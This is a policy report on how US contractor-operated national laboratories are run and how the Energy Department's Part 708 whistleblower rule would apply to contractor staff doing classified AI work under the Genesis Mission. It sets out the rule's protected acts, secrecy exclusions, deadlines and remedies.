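# Contractor-operated national laboratories as a template for classified AI workforces

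## What is a contractor-operated national laboratory?

The United States Department of Energy owns 17 national laboratories. Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore design nuclear weapons; others build particle accelerators, study materials or run some of the world's largest supercomputers. At 16 of them, a company, a university or a joint venture runs the site under contract and employs the scientists and technicians, who are not government employees. This arrangement is usually called government-owned, contractor-operated, or GOCO.

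The arrangement matters for AI because the laboratories are taking on more AI work, most visibly under the Genesis Mission, a federal programme launched in 2025. If secret AI research moves to these sites, the people doing it will probably work for a contractor. Their treatment when they report a danger will then depend on rules written for contractor staff, which are hard to understand without knowing how the arrangement works.

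### Owner, employer, director, payer

The government owns (or sometimes leases) the land, buildings and equipment, and a contractor runs the laboratory under a management and operating contract. The definition of such a contract in the Code of Federal Regulations' *DOE Contractor Employee Protection Program* (2019), the whistleblower rule better known as Part 708, covers agreements for the "operation, maintenance, or support" of a research, production or testing establishment that serves wholly or mainly the Department of Energy's programmes. The contractor hires, pays, promotes and dismisses the staff. At Los Alamos, for example, Triad National Security, LLC pays both the physicists and their line managers.

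It is less clear who directs the work. In the original design, the government sets the strategy and provides the money, and the contractor decides how to do the work. *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (Gallo 2026), a briefing for Congress, notes that in practice the department also keeps a field office of its own employees beside each contractor-run laboratory to supervise daily operations. The division of responsibility has also changed. According to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, the department's Office of Science has recently let laboratory directors, who are contractor employees, approve the formal stages of 20 projects at nine laboratories.

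The government bears most of the risk. The Department of Energy reimburses the contractor's allowable costs, meaning the expenses it has agreed to cover, and normally pays a fee on top. The contractor can lose the fee, its reputation and eventually the contract, but the long-term costs fall on the government. The department's *Agency Financial Report Fiscal Year 2025* (2025) puts its liabilities at $714 billion, of which $539 billion is for environmental clean-up and disposal, mostly from making nuclear weapons. The department's accounts also include changes in the cost of the contractors' pension plans.

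### From one wartime contract to 17 laboratories

The model began in the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build an atomic bomb. In 1943 the University of California began running Los Alamos under a government contract. The university employed the staff, while the government owned the site and decided what it was for.

After the war, the government wanted to keep control of plutonium and enriched uranium without losing the academics and industrial firms that knew how to produce and use them. In its own history, the Department of Energy (2021) presents the GOCO contract as the way to reconcile these aims. Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission in 1946, and the Department of Energy, created in 1977, inherited the laboratories and their contracts.

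The 16 contractor-run laboratories are now among the federally funded research and development centres. Gallo counts 41 of these centres across 12 sponsoring agencies. Federal procurement rules give these centres access to government data, staff and facilities beyond what an ordinary contractor gets. In return, a centre must act in the public interest, stay free of organisational conflicts of interest and disclose its affairs fully to its sponsor. A contract initially runs for up to five years, and after a review the agency can renew it for up to five more at a time.

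The four laboratories that matter most for this subject had these operators in February 2026, according to Gallo:

| Laboratory | Operator | Federally funded research, fiscal 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos | Triad National Security, LLC | $3.9 billion |
| Lawrence Livermore | Lawrence Livermore National Security, LLC | $2.2 billion |
| Sandia | National Technology and Engineering Solutions of Sandia, LLC | $4.6 billion |
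| Oak Ridge | UT-Battelle, LLC | $2.1 billion |

These names mean little to outsiders because each company exists to hold one contract. Triad's members are Battelle Memorial Institute (a non-profit research organisation), the Texas A&M University System and the University of California. Battelle and the University of Tennessee each own half of UT-Battelle. Sandia's operator is a subsidiary of Honeywell. When a contract changes hands, most of the staff stay and work for the new contractor. Someone who joined Los Alamos in 2000 and stayed has worked for the University of California, then from 2006 for a consortium, and since 2018 for Triad.

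The National Energy Technology Laboratory (NETL), which works mainly on fossil fuels and related technology, is the exception among the 17. *The NETL Unique Advantage of Being a Government-Owned, Government-Operated Laboratory*, which Anderson wrote as NETL's director, describes it as the only one that the government both owns and operates.

### How many people this concerns

The department's federal workforce is small and shrinking. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Management Challenges at the Department of Energy* (2025) reports that the department had 15,705 federal employees and lost more than 3,500 of them during 2025 through resignations, retirements and other personnel actions. That leaves roughly 12,000. More than 90 percent of the department's funding goes to contractors.

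The largest part of the contractor workforce is at the National Nuclear Security Administration, the semi-autonomous agency within the Department of Energy that looks after the weapons stockpile. In its budget request for fiscal 2027, the department puts the workforce of the agency's laboratories, plants and sites at about 60,000. The previous year's request (Department of Energy, 2025) put it at 65,500; both are round numbers, and the difference may partly reflect how the department counts. By comparison, the department budgeted for 1,846 full-time federal posts under the agency's salaries account in fiscal 2026, or about one for every 32 people at the sites. The clean-up of old weapons sites adds a contractor workforce of over 25,000, according to GAO (2026). An undated and probably old Department of Energy page, *DOE Laboratory DEI and Workforce Demographics*, gives a total of over 50,000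 for the 17 laboratories, but that figure overlaps with the weapons agency's because both include Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia.

### Why keep it, and what is wrong with it

The oldest argument for the model is that contractors can hire scientists more easily than the government can. Gallo traces it to World War II, when officials thought the civil service was too rigid to recruit and keep good scientists, and that belief has lasted. Contractors are exempt from many federal restrictions on pay and hiring. Private firms pay AI researchers far above any government scale, so this exemption would probably matter more for them than for most laboratory staff.

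Another argument for the model is continuity. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has operated under the same contract since 1964, and a contract that long lets staff build up expertise that a series of short contracts would disperse. The department (2021) reports that the model is credited with the laboratories' "sustained vitality", though the department owns the laboratories and so is not an independent source.

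Contractor operation may also make advice more independent. Procurement rules require objective advice, and a scientist whose boss is not a government official may find it easier to tell the government something unwelcome. I would not put too much weight on this, since a laboratory operator, like any contractor with a single dominant customer, has obvious reasons to keep that customer happy. The independence is mainly from the civil service hierarchy.

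The standing criticism is that nobody is clearly accountable. A Senate subcommittee complained in 1992 of an "inadequate, inconsistent patchwork" of federal controls over these centres, and the department's oversight of contractors has been on GAO's list of high-risk areas since 1990. Much of the evidence comes from Los Alamos. In 2004 the laboratory closed for seven months, at a cost of $370 million, because classified data had been mishandled and a laser accident had partly blinded a student. Health and safety problems later contributed to the decision to replace its operator, but the team that won the contract in 2018 included the University of California, which had been a partner in the team that had just lost it.

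Changing a laboratory's operator may not help much. Congress pushed the Department of Energy towards competitive bidding from fiscal 1998, and in 2009 it concluded that the new contractors had in most cases not outperformed the old ones.

Some critics make nearly the opposite complaint. In 2013 three think tanks with quite different politics, including the Heritage Foundation and the Center for American Progress, argued that the department was micromanaging its laboratories, with hundreds of field-office staff checking decisions that laboratory managers should make. Both complaints can be right, because a long chain of approvals slows the work and also lets each approver assume that someone else is responsible.

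Since 2002 the department has moved towards contractor assurance systems, in which the contractor collects evidence on its own performance and the department reviews it. GAO's *DOE Contracting* (2026), which covers the clean-up sites, finds that the department evaluates these systems without criteria or definitions of key terms. That finding may not apply to the research laboratories. But with fewer federal staff and more self-assessment, the department increasingly relies on the contractor's employees to speak up about trouble inside a laboratory.

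### Why the employer's name decides the law

A federal employee in the department's Los Alamos field office and a Triad employee at the lab might both report the same safety violation. If their bosses punish them for it, only the federal employee can use the Whistleblower Protection Act, the main whistleblower statute for federal staff, because it does not cover contractor employees.

The department gave this reason for writing its own rule, Part 708, in 1992. The Department of Energy's *Revisions to the DOE Contractor Employee Protection Program* (2019), which updated the rule, explains that contractors run most of the department's facilities and that their employees "far outnumber" its own. A law for federal staff therefore left out most of the people who might see something go wrong. Two statutes partly overlap with Part 708: Section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act, for nuclear workers,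 and Section 4712 of Title 41 of the US Code, for employees of federal contractors generally.

### Secrets and clearances

The laboratories operate under two systems of secrecy. One covers Restricted Data, a category in the Atomic Energy Act for information on the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. This information is secret from the moment it exists, no matter who creates it, until the government declassifies it or removes it from the category.

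Other military, intelligence and diplomatic secrets are national security information, which a presidential executive order governs. Under that order, an official has to decide that information is secret and classify it as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret. Classified AI work with no nuclear content would fall under this second system.

A person needs a clearance and a need to know to see either kind. The department's higher clearance, Q, allows access to Restricted Data at every level and to national security information up to Top Secret. The lower one, L, allows access to Restricted Data only at the Confidential level and to national security information up to Secret.

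A laboratory employee works for the contractor, but the department grants the employee's clearance and can revoke it. Either body can therefore end a laboratory career, but Part 708 covers only the contractor, because it defines retaliation as an action "taken by a contractor against an employee".

### The parts of a retaliation claim

Whistleblower laws differ a good deal, but claims under them all have the same basic structure. Suppose an engineer at Oak Ridge writes to the department's field office that someone has switched off a ventilation alarm, and a month later her manager demotes her.

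To have a claim, she must first have done something that Part 708 protects. Disclosing information qualifies if she reasonably believed it revealed a substantial violation of law, a substantial and specific danger to health or safety, or wrongdoing such as fraud or gross mismanagement, even if she turns out to be wrong. The rule also protects taking part in a congressional proceeding and, under certain conditions, refusing dangerous or unlawful work.

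The rule protects a disclosure only if both its content and its recipient qualify. Eligible recipients are department officials, members of Congress, other government officials who oversee the site, the employer itself, and any contractor above it in the contracting chain. The field office qualifies, but newspapers and colleagues at other laboratories do not. Lawyers call a disclosure that meets both conditions a protected disclosure.

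Then comes the harm, which here is the demotion. Dismissal would count, and so would threats or a cut in pay.

Most of the argument tends to be about the causal link. Part 708 has two tests for it, which seem to conflict but apply to different sides. Its definition of retaliation covers only action that the employer would not have taken "but for" the disclosure, which is a demanding test. Under its section on proof, however, the engineer must show only that the disclosure was a contributing factor, one reason among possibly several. She must show this by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning it is more likely than not. The burden on the "but for" question then falls on the contractor, which must prove by the stricter standard of clear and convincing evidence that it would have demoted her anyway.

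If she wins, the remedy can include her old job, back pay, preference for a transfer and her reasonable legal costs. These remedies concern only her employment, and other people decide whether the alarm was off and whether to switch it back on.

Secrecy rules can defeat the claim before any of these questions come up. Part 708 does not cover a complaint based on the same facts as a disclosure in which the employee improperly revealed Restricted Data or other classified or sensitive information. An engineer with a valid warning about a classified system therefore has to find a listed recipient who is also legally allowed to hear it.

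## How much advanced AI work is going to the laboratories?

The laboratories are taking on a lot of AI work, but most of what is publicly documented applies AI to science. There is no public evidence that any developer trains its leading models inside a national laboratory. Companies have so far contributed models, software and computing credits, and none of the announcements below describes a company moving the teams that build its models to a laboratory.

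### What the executive order sets up

President Trump created the Genesis Mission on 24 November 2025 with Executive Order 14363, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025). The order compares the mission to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The comparison is a bit misleading about the workforce, because the Manhattan Project gathered scientists at secret sites. The Genesis Mission instead gives scientists, most of them at their existing institutions, a shared computing system and a list of problems to work on.

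The shared system is the American Science and Security Platform. It is meant to combine the laboratories' supercomputers and secure cloud computing with federal scientific datasets, robotic laboratory equipment and AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. It will also offer foundation models, large AI models that users can adapt to many tasks. The order provides for "large-scale model training", so the department could build big models itself. But the foundation models the order lists are "domain-specific", meaning they are for particular sciences, unlike the general-purpose systems that OpenAI and Anthropic sell.

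The order sets most of its deadlines in days from signing, which gives these dates:

| Deadline | What the Energy Secretary had to do |
|---|---|
| 23 January 2026 | List at least 20 science and technology challenges |
| 22 February 2026 | Identify available computing, including industry's |
| 24 March 2026 | Choose the first datasets and models, and plan how to add more securely |
| 22 July 2026 | Review the laboratories' capacity for experiments that AI directs |
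| 21 August 2026 | Seek to demonstrate a first working version on at least one challenge |
| 24 November 2026, then yearly | Report to the President |

The order requires the platform to meet "applicable classification" requirements and creates no new category of information, so the existing rules for Restricted Data and national security information carry over.

The terms for outsiders are stricter but vague. Collaborators from outside the government must comply with classification, privacy and export-control rules, and the Secretary must set up procedures for "the highest standards of vetting and authorization" of everyone who wants access. The order does not define those standards or explain how they relate to a security clearance. It also provides no appeal for people who fail the vetting and no protection for people who report problems with the platform. Researchers whose work depends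 on the platform could therefore lose that work while keeping their clearance and, formally, their job.

The order names two main arrangements for private partners and allows others. One is the cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), a contract for joint research between a laboratory and an outside company. The other is a user facility partnership, which lets outsiders use a laboratory's equipment. The choice of arrangement affects which employment protections apply to a company's staff.

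### What the first year delivered

Early in 2026 Darío Gil, the Energy Department's under secretary for science and director of the Genesis Mission, promised a basic working version of the mission's platform within the year. In FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year*, he also described how teams were using AI to attack and defend the system. The department had unveiled the platform by the mission's first anniversary, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*.

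The platform has been unveiled, but it is unclear how much of it works. *The Genesis Mission* (Department of Energy, 2025), the department's overview page, still said in September 2026 that the mission "is building" the platform, although researchers were supposed to be using parts of it by then. When the department chose its first research projects in July, it promised the winners agent software, supercomputer time and models from industry partners.

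Those projects came out of a $293 million call for applications that the department issued in March. It had already committed more than $320 million in December 2025 to AI models, robotics and automated laboratories, according to GovConWire, a trade news site. The department gave a breakdown of the 278 winning projects in *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026):

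| Type of lead institution | Projects |
|---|---|
| Universities | 168 |
| National laboratories | 87 |
| Companies | 19 |
| Non-profit organisations | 4 |

The laboratories lead fewer than a third of the projects. Many of the people on these projects will be university employees, so the contractor rules that this report mainly covers won't apply to them. Companies lead few projects but take part in many. Of the 342 participating institutions, 157 are companies and 16 are national laboratories. The department warned that selecting a project did not commit it to providing funding.

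In October the department added 12 larger awards worth $159 million in total, along with six smaller ones, and put the first-year total at 297 projects. The projects listed in *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (Department of Energy, 2026) are mostly recognisably civilian science. For example, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory will develop software that runs particle accelerators, and Fermilab will use AI to design microchips that survive radiation and extreme cold. Gil said in November that the department had received more than 5,000 proposals for the awards, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*.

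The department named 24 AI companies as collaborators in December 2025. The companies join the mission mainly through the Genesis Mission Consortium, which began in February 2026 and is also open to universities and philanthropies. Its membership grew from about 40 organisations in July to around 70 by the first anniversary.

The value of the companies' commitments has grown too. In July the Department of Energy (2026) announced more than $800 million in partner support. On 8 October the White House announced that 11 partners had committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits, as Wilkinson (2026) reported in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*. Two chipmakers promised more than 60 percent of that total, with $1 billion from Nvidia and $500 million from AMD. OpenAI promised $200 million, and Anthropic and Google are also contributing.

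I would be cautious about treating these sums as ordinary investment. They consist largely of products and services, which companies presumably value at close to their own prices, and those prices may be well above the cost of providing them. The July and October figures probably also overlap, because FedScoop's anniversary article puts all of industry's commitments at $2.5 billion.

Public funding is less certain than the announcements suggest. In July the administration announced more than $5 billion in commitments from over 15 federal agencies (White House, *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission*, 2026). But both chambers of Congress rejected a request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office in fiscal 2027, and a Senate draft would cap Genesis-related work across three offices at about $468 million. Congress had not settled the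 funding by the anniversary, when Gil told FedScoop that a lack of money was limiting the mission. He also disputes reports that his office was diverting other research funds to Genesis (Zhang, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, 2026).

If the budget stays tight, the laboratories will probably rely more on models that companies lend or give them than on large models of their own. That would bring more AI into the laboratories without moving the work of building it there.

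### Open science with commercial models

Most of the documented activity is open research in which scientists use AI built by others. Gil told FedScoop that AI is the newest instrument for researchers and that his department had deliberately put the science ahead of the AI. A chemist who asks a commercial model to suggest a new catalyst is doing advanced work with AI, but not the kind of AI research that concerns people worried about dangerous systems.

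The laboratories build some of the software used with the models. In autumn 2026 the department released Genesis Agent Skills, public tools that give AI coding assistants specialised scientific guidance. Ten laboratories contributed, according to *DOE Introduces Advanced Coding Assistants to Accelerate Scientific Research*, but Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia were not among them. The department also opened applications for a Genesis Open Models Initiative in August 2026, so some model development may also be public.

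An AI agent that controls a particle accelerator or a robotic chemistry laboratory could still damage equipment or hurt someone. A technician who reported this would be making the kind of ordinary safety complaint that the existing rules were written for. She could usually describe what happened without revealing classified information, though a company's trade secrets might limit what she could say.

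### Commercial models on classified networks

A commercial model on a classified network is a much closer match for the problem, and the clearest documented case is at Los Alamos. In January 2025 OpenAI announced that it would install one of its reasoning models on the laboratory's Venado supercomputer, for researchers from Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia to share. Los Alamos planned to move the machine to a classified network.

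Anthropic's best-known arrangement is with Livermore, which made Claude models available to its workforce of about 10,000 in July 2025. This general staff rollout is not evidence that Claude runs on Livermore's classified systems.

Both announcements are from 2025 and provide little evidence of what is running at the end of 2026. Either company could since have replaced its models, extended its agreement or lost it. The consortium's October commitments do not settle the question, because Wilkinson reports the amounts by company, not by laboratory. Neither OpenAI's $200 million nor Anthropic's undisclosed share is a measure of the company's classified work.

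Running a finished model this way also splits the knowledge needed for a good warning between the laboratory and the company, unless someone has access to both. Suppose a weapons physicist at Los Alamos notices that a model is giving subtly wrong answers to certain questions. She can see the classified conversation but may know nothing about how the company trained the model. An engineer at the company might recognise the fault at once, but he cannot see the evidence without a clearance and a need to know.

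### Models the weapons agency builds itself

The National Nuclear Security Administration could also develop its own classified models, but very little about this is public. As part of the July 2026 announcements, the Pentagon and the agency planned to use AI to shorten design, testing and certification, according to Exchange Monitor's *White House announces $5 billion in federal investments to Genesis Mission*. This plan to use AI leaves open who would build the models.

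"Classified model development" at a laboratory could range from training a narrow model to imitate a slow physics simulation to retraining a general-purpose commercial model on decades of weapons data. The retrained model could contain Restricted Data, in which case it would have to stay on classified systems, and the people who understood it best would be cleared laboratory employees.

The lack of announcements is weak evidence, since an agency that builds nuclear weapons would not necessarily publicise such a project. The public record does not show how many people do this work or how capable their models are. Those who work at the laboratories are probably contractor employees.

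Secrecy also makes it harder to be sure what commercial developers are doing. A company could in principle be training a model at a classified site without saying so, although it would find it hard to hide moving the development of its leading models there from investors, suppliers and its own staff. As far as outsiders can tell, no company has moved that work to the laboratories, so the question of how laboratory rules would treat the people who build the most advanced AI is still hypothetical.

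### Has the government proposed moving the work?

A reader looking for such a proposal will find new terminology in federal documents. On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in official communications, as far as the law allows. The order also calls for a proposed federal definition of the term, according to Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move*.

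The Energy Department's October awards announcement already refers to "Super Intelligence (SI)" throughout, although several of the projects it lists still have "AI" in their titles. A Justice Department memorandum of 13 October also uses the new term, as Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes. Researchers have long used "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than people, but an "SI tool" in a federal document may be just a coding assistant, so this report keeps to "AI".

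The Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump announced on 4 October, is the body most likely to propose a transfer. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The other three leaders come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the Office of Personnel Management, which manages the federal civil service. None of the four represents the Energy Department, which would be odd if the main plan were to move AI development to its laboratories.

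The Super Intelligence Force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days from then to report, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. That makes the report due around 12 February 2027. The force is to assess the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend what role the federal government should play. The charter also covers how the government learns about breaches and other incidents, and how it could respond better under its existing powers, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI*.

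News coverage up to early December 2026 reports no proposal from the force to move AI work to the laboratories. At its first official meeting, the force commissioned a separate risk report from the President's science advisers and did not discuss new laws or rules. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* reports that the force will not act as a research laboratory. Because the federal role in AI is such a broad question, the force could still recommend where the most sensitive work should take place.

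For now, the government's arrangements with the AI companies leave them to develop the models themselves, on their own premises. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official among the force's leaders, is to build a system for the companies to warn the government early of hacks and other incidents. On 3 December the force met six companies that had signed a voluntary White House accord in September: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. They agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of the year to monitor the safety of their models, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by 31 January 2027.

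## How does the Energy Department's whistleblower rule for contractors work?

When a contractor employee complains of retaliation under Part 708, the Energy Department handles the whole case itself. A field office screens the complaint, then the Office of Hearings and Appeals (OHA) investigates it, holds a hearing and decides the case. According to the department's web page *Whistleblower Hearings and Appeals*, the programme's main purpose is to encourage contractor employees to disclose practices they believe are unsafe, illegal, fraudulent or wasteful.

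An employee can lose the protection by telling the wrong person or by filing too late, so the exact wording matters.

### Who can complain

The rule in the Code of Federal Regulations covers employees of a laboratory's operator and its subcontractors, as long as the employer's work is directly related to activities at a site that the Energy Department owns or leases. At Los Alamos, for example, both a subcontractor's welder and a physicist employed by Triad, the laboratory's operator, can use it.

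Former employees qualify only if they allege that the contractor dismissed them for a protected act. Read literally, the rule excludes an engineer who resigned and then lost a job offer because her old manager gave her a bad reference. Its definition of an employee also excludes job applicants.

### The three protected acts

Part 708 protects disclosing information, taking part in certain proceedings and refusing certain work.

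Employees can also disclose gross waste of funds and abuse of authority, but the rule's qualifiers exclude a lot. A minor breach of procedure is not a "substantial" violation, and a general worry about where a research programme is heading is probably not a "specific" danger, so the rule could exclude some warnings about AI.

The list of permitted recipients includes department officials only if their duties include managing programmes, or investigating or enforcing rules that concern contractors or the subject of a contract. A federal scientist with no such duties might not count. The rule does not protect going to a newspaper, even if the story is accurate and contains nothing secret.

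The rule lists members of Congress but does not mention their staff or committee staff, who do much of the work on such reports. An employee who emailed a committee aide might have to argue that this counted as telling the member. The general statutes for contractor employees are clearer because they also protect disclosures to representatives of congressional committees, according to the National Law Review's *EO 14438 Raises Whistleblower Retaliation Risks for Federal Contractors* (2026).

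An executive order of 20 November 2026 may make contractors more nervous about dealing with Congress. They must now tell the White House and their contracting agency immediately when Congress asks about their work with the executive branch, or risk losing contracts. The order does not address employees, so Part 708's list of who can receive protected disclosures should still stand. But the National Law Review warns that managers may be unsure how to react when they learn that an employee has been talking to Congress.

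The rule protects participation only in congressional proceedings and cases under Part 708. A colleague who testifies for a demoted engineer at her OHA hearing is protected, but the rule's wording does not cover one who testifies in a state court.

The rule sets its strictest conditions for protecting employees who refuse to do work. The employee must believe that the work would break a federal health or safety law, or must reasonably fear that it would seriously injure her, her colleagues or the public. The fear is reasonable if a reasonable person in her position would see a substantial risk of a serious accident, or if she lacks the training to do the work safely.

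Before refusing the work, she must also ask her employer to correct the violation or remove the danger, and the employer must refuse. Within 30 days of refusing the work, she must report the problem to one of the permitted recipients and give her reasons. Her employer is a permitted recipient, so a written note to her manager should be enough. The rule does not define when delay becomes a refusal, so it is unclear whether an employer that promises to look into the problem and then does nothing has refused.

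The protection for refusal covers only health and safety. A scientist whose manager tells her to falsify a progress report can report the instruction as fraud, but Part 708 would not protect her for refusing to write the report unless the falsehood also endangered someone or broke a health or safety law. The Department of Energy's *Whistleblower Protections for Contractor Employees* (2000), part of its purchasing rules, describes the protection more loosely as covering "illegal or dangerous activities", but those rules only implement Part 708.

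### Secrets, anonymity and other exclusions

The most important exclusion for classified work is § 708.4(d), which bars complaints by employees who improperly revealed classified or sensitive information while making a disclosure or taking part in a proceeding.

An engineer who reports a safety problem to the right field office official could lose her right to complain about retaliation if she attaches a classified diagram that the official isn't cleared to see, even if her warning is correct. The rule's text has no exception for an honest mistake. It also doesn't treat the classified attachment separately from the rest of the warning, so one improper page could defeat the whole complaint.

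The rule does not define "sensitive" information, so it is unclear how much the exclusion covers. The exclusion applies only if the disclosure violates an executive order, a statute or a regulation, so a breach of the contractor's own confidentiality policy would not be enough by itself.

Secrecy also makes it harder to file a complaint. An employee must submit a signed, specific description of her disclosure, and the department must send the employer a copy. Submissions to OHA normally have to be electronic. The judge can put confidential documents under a protective order, but Part 708 sets out no procedure for classified filings or hearings. An employee whose warning was classified therefore has to describe it precisely enough to support her case without revealing its classified content.

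A contractor employee cannot complain anonymously, because under § 708.12 the department cannot keep a complainant's identity confidential. Witnesses get a little more protection. An investigator can agree to keep a witness's name within the Office of Hearings and Appeals unless the law requires its release or the director decides that release is unavoidable.

Part 708 also excludes discrimination claims and, in general, ordinary disputes about pay and conditions. An employee cannot bring a complaint based on misconduct that she deliberately caused or knowingly joined, unless she acted at her employer's direction.

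An employee generally cannot pursue a complaint about the same facts under both Part 708 and another law. If she files elsewhere after starting a Part 708 case, the department will dismiss the Part 708 case. She can return to Part 708 if the other body finds it has no jurisdiction, or if an inspector general makes an initial inquiry under the contractor rules and decides not to pursue her complaint. One cross-reference in this part of the rule points to the 90-day filing limit instead of these exceptions, apparently because the department didn't update it when renumbering the sections in 2019.

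### One complaint through the calendar

The Oak Ridge engineer whose manager demoted her over the ventilation alarm must first use the laboratory's grievance procedure, if it has one that applies to her. The time limit for her complaint to the department stops running while she does. If the grievance has not produced a final decision after 150 days, she can go to the department.

If there is no such procedure, the schedule looks like this when everyone uses all the time available:

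| Step | Days allowed | Total since the demotion |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer files her complaint with the field office | 90 | 90 |
| Field office sends the contractor a copy | 15 | 105 |
| Contractor responds | 15 | 120 |
| Engineer comments, and field office refers the case to OHA | 25 | 145 |
| Investigator reports | 60 | 205 |
| Judge holds a hearing | 90 | 295 |
| Judge decides | 60 | 355 |
| Losing side gives notice of appeal | 15 | 370 |
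| Losing side files its arguments | 15 | 385 |
| Other side responds | 20 | 405 |
| OHA's director decides | 60 | 465 |
| Losing side petitions the Secretary of Energy | 30 | 495 |
| Losing side files its arguments | 15 | 510 |
| Other side responds | 20 | 530 |
| Secretary decides | No limit | Open |

The nominal total is 530 days, or 440 from the day she files. The judge's decision should come 265 days after filing. The schedule can easily run longer, since OHA's director can add 30 days to the investigation. The judge's 60 days to decide begin only when the hearing transcript and any later written arguments arrive, and the rule sets no deadline for the transcript.

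The field office is an awkward choice for the first decision because it supervises the contractor and may have received the original warning. It can dismiss a complaint that is late, frivolous or outside the rule. It can also dismiss a complaint if the contractor formally offers the remedy the employee wants, or a remedy the department considers equivalent. Such an offer can bring quick relief, but the dismissal ends the case without a finding on whether the contractor retaliated.

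The engineer has 10 days to appeal a dismissal to OHA's director, who should decide within 30 days. If she wins the appeal, the case continues about 40 days behind the schedule in the table.

An OHA investigator can enter the site, copy records and take sworn statements, and the contractor must make its employees available for interviews. The investigator then leaves the case. OHA's director appoints an attorney as the judge, who hears witnesses under oath and can issue subpoenas. The judge can use the investigator's report but does not have to follow it. The director hears any appeal, and the Secretary will change the result only in extraordinary circumstances. OHA is separate from the field office, but every decision-maker works for the department.

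The deadlines are much stricter for the employee than for the department. If she files her complaint late, the field office can reject it or accept it if she has a good excuse. If she misses the 10-day limit for appealing a dismissal, the process ends. The department faces no consequence for being late. Under § 708.42, the Secretary can extend any deadline, and a missed deadline does not give either side a right to overturn the decision.

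This provision also protects employees, since a contractor cannot avoid a ruling against it by arguing that OHA took too long. But delay usually hurts the employee more than the contractor. A dismissed engineer may have no salary while she waits, and Part 708 has no provision for taking a stalled case to court.

### Who has to prove what

The employee has to prove only that her act was a contributing factor, although the definition of retaliation contains the stricter "but for" test. If she also had to prove every part of the definition, the easier test would be pointless, because any act that meets the "but for" test is also a contributing factor.

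Section 708.29 also requires the employee to connect her act only to "alleged acts of retaliation", which need not yet meet the full definition of retaliation. The "but for" question still decides the case, but the contractor must prove its side of that question by clear and convincing evidence.

This makes a large difference when the evidence is mixed. Suppose the contractor argues that it demoted the engineer because her project had lost funding. The judge finds that her report about the alarm also played a part, but thinks there is a 60 percent chance that she would have been demoted anyway. If she had to prove that the report was a "but for" cause, she would lose. Under § 708.29 she should win, because the contractor must show much more than a 60 percent likelihood, though the standard has no exact number.

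### What a successful employee gets

The judge can order the employee's old job back, back pay, a transfer preference, her legal costs (including expert witnesses) and any other remedy necessary to end the violation and provide relief. If the contractor appeals to OHA's director, the judge can order it to reinstate her during the appeal but cannot order it to pay her any money yet.

Part 708 does not provide for a jury, and it does not list punitive damages or compensation for distress. An employee might argue that the broad wording about other remedies covers distress, but she could not count on it. The rule also sets no fine for a manager who retaliates. An employee who loses pays her own costs, which could discourage someone already out of work.

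The department enforces its decisions through the contract. If a contractor does not comply, a contracting officer may disallow some of its costs or terminate the contract, and the contractor can dispute either step. The department is unlikely to end a multibillion-dollar laboratory contract over one demotion, so disallowing costs is probably the more realistic threat.

### Changes in 2019 and 2025

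The Department of Energy created Part 708 in 1992, revised it in 1999 and did not revise it again until 2019, when it began requiring an investigation before every hearing. Until then, an employee could skip the investigation to get a faster decision, although few did. The department said that hearings without an investigation tended to lose focus, which put employees at a disadvantage, especially those without a lawyer.

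Two other changes could work against employees. A judge can now dismiss a case before the investigation is finished if the investigator recommends it. To dismiss a case as meritless at this stage, the judge must find no genuine dispute about the important facts, and the department expected such dismissals to be rare. The revision also stopped OHA's director from considering new facts on appeal, so an employee who finds better evidence after the hearing may be unable to use it.

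The 2019 revision made the start of the process fairer to employees by letting them see and answer the contractor's response, as OHA had ruled in a 2016 case that they should. It also added the provision on missed deadlines.

The only commenter on the 2019 proposal was concerned that it did not highlight whistleblowers' rights under federal statutes and Labor Department rules. The department replied that OHA should not impose requirements about programmes it does not run. The notices that contractors must post under Part 708 therefore need to cover only Part 708, even though an employee who chooses one route may lose access to another.

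In 2025 the department removed § 708.10, which encouraged the two sides to try mediation and similar methods. It explained in *Revisions to the Office of Hearings and Appeals Procedural Regulations* (2025) that the section created no rights and no statute required it. The department used a direct final rule, a quick procedure for changes an agency expects to be uncontroversial.

Three people commented. Bridget Dooling, a professor, objected to the quick procedure, and one anonymous commenter feared that employees would be less likely to hear about mediation. In a second notice under the same title, the Department of Energy (2025) replied that it would keep telling employees about mediation. It let the removal take effect on 13 August 2025, a month late. The removal probably has little practical effect, because judges must still give both sides the contact details of the department's dispute-resolution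 office.

### The 2026 attempt to set an expiry date

On 29 May 2026 the department used the same quick procedure for a much larger change, a direct final rule that would have put expiry dates on 28 parts of its regulations (Department of Energy, 2026). Part 708 would have expired on 13 July 2027 unless the Secretary extended it. The rule for the Human Reliability Program, which screens staff in sensitive nuclear posts, would have lasted until 13 July 2031.

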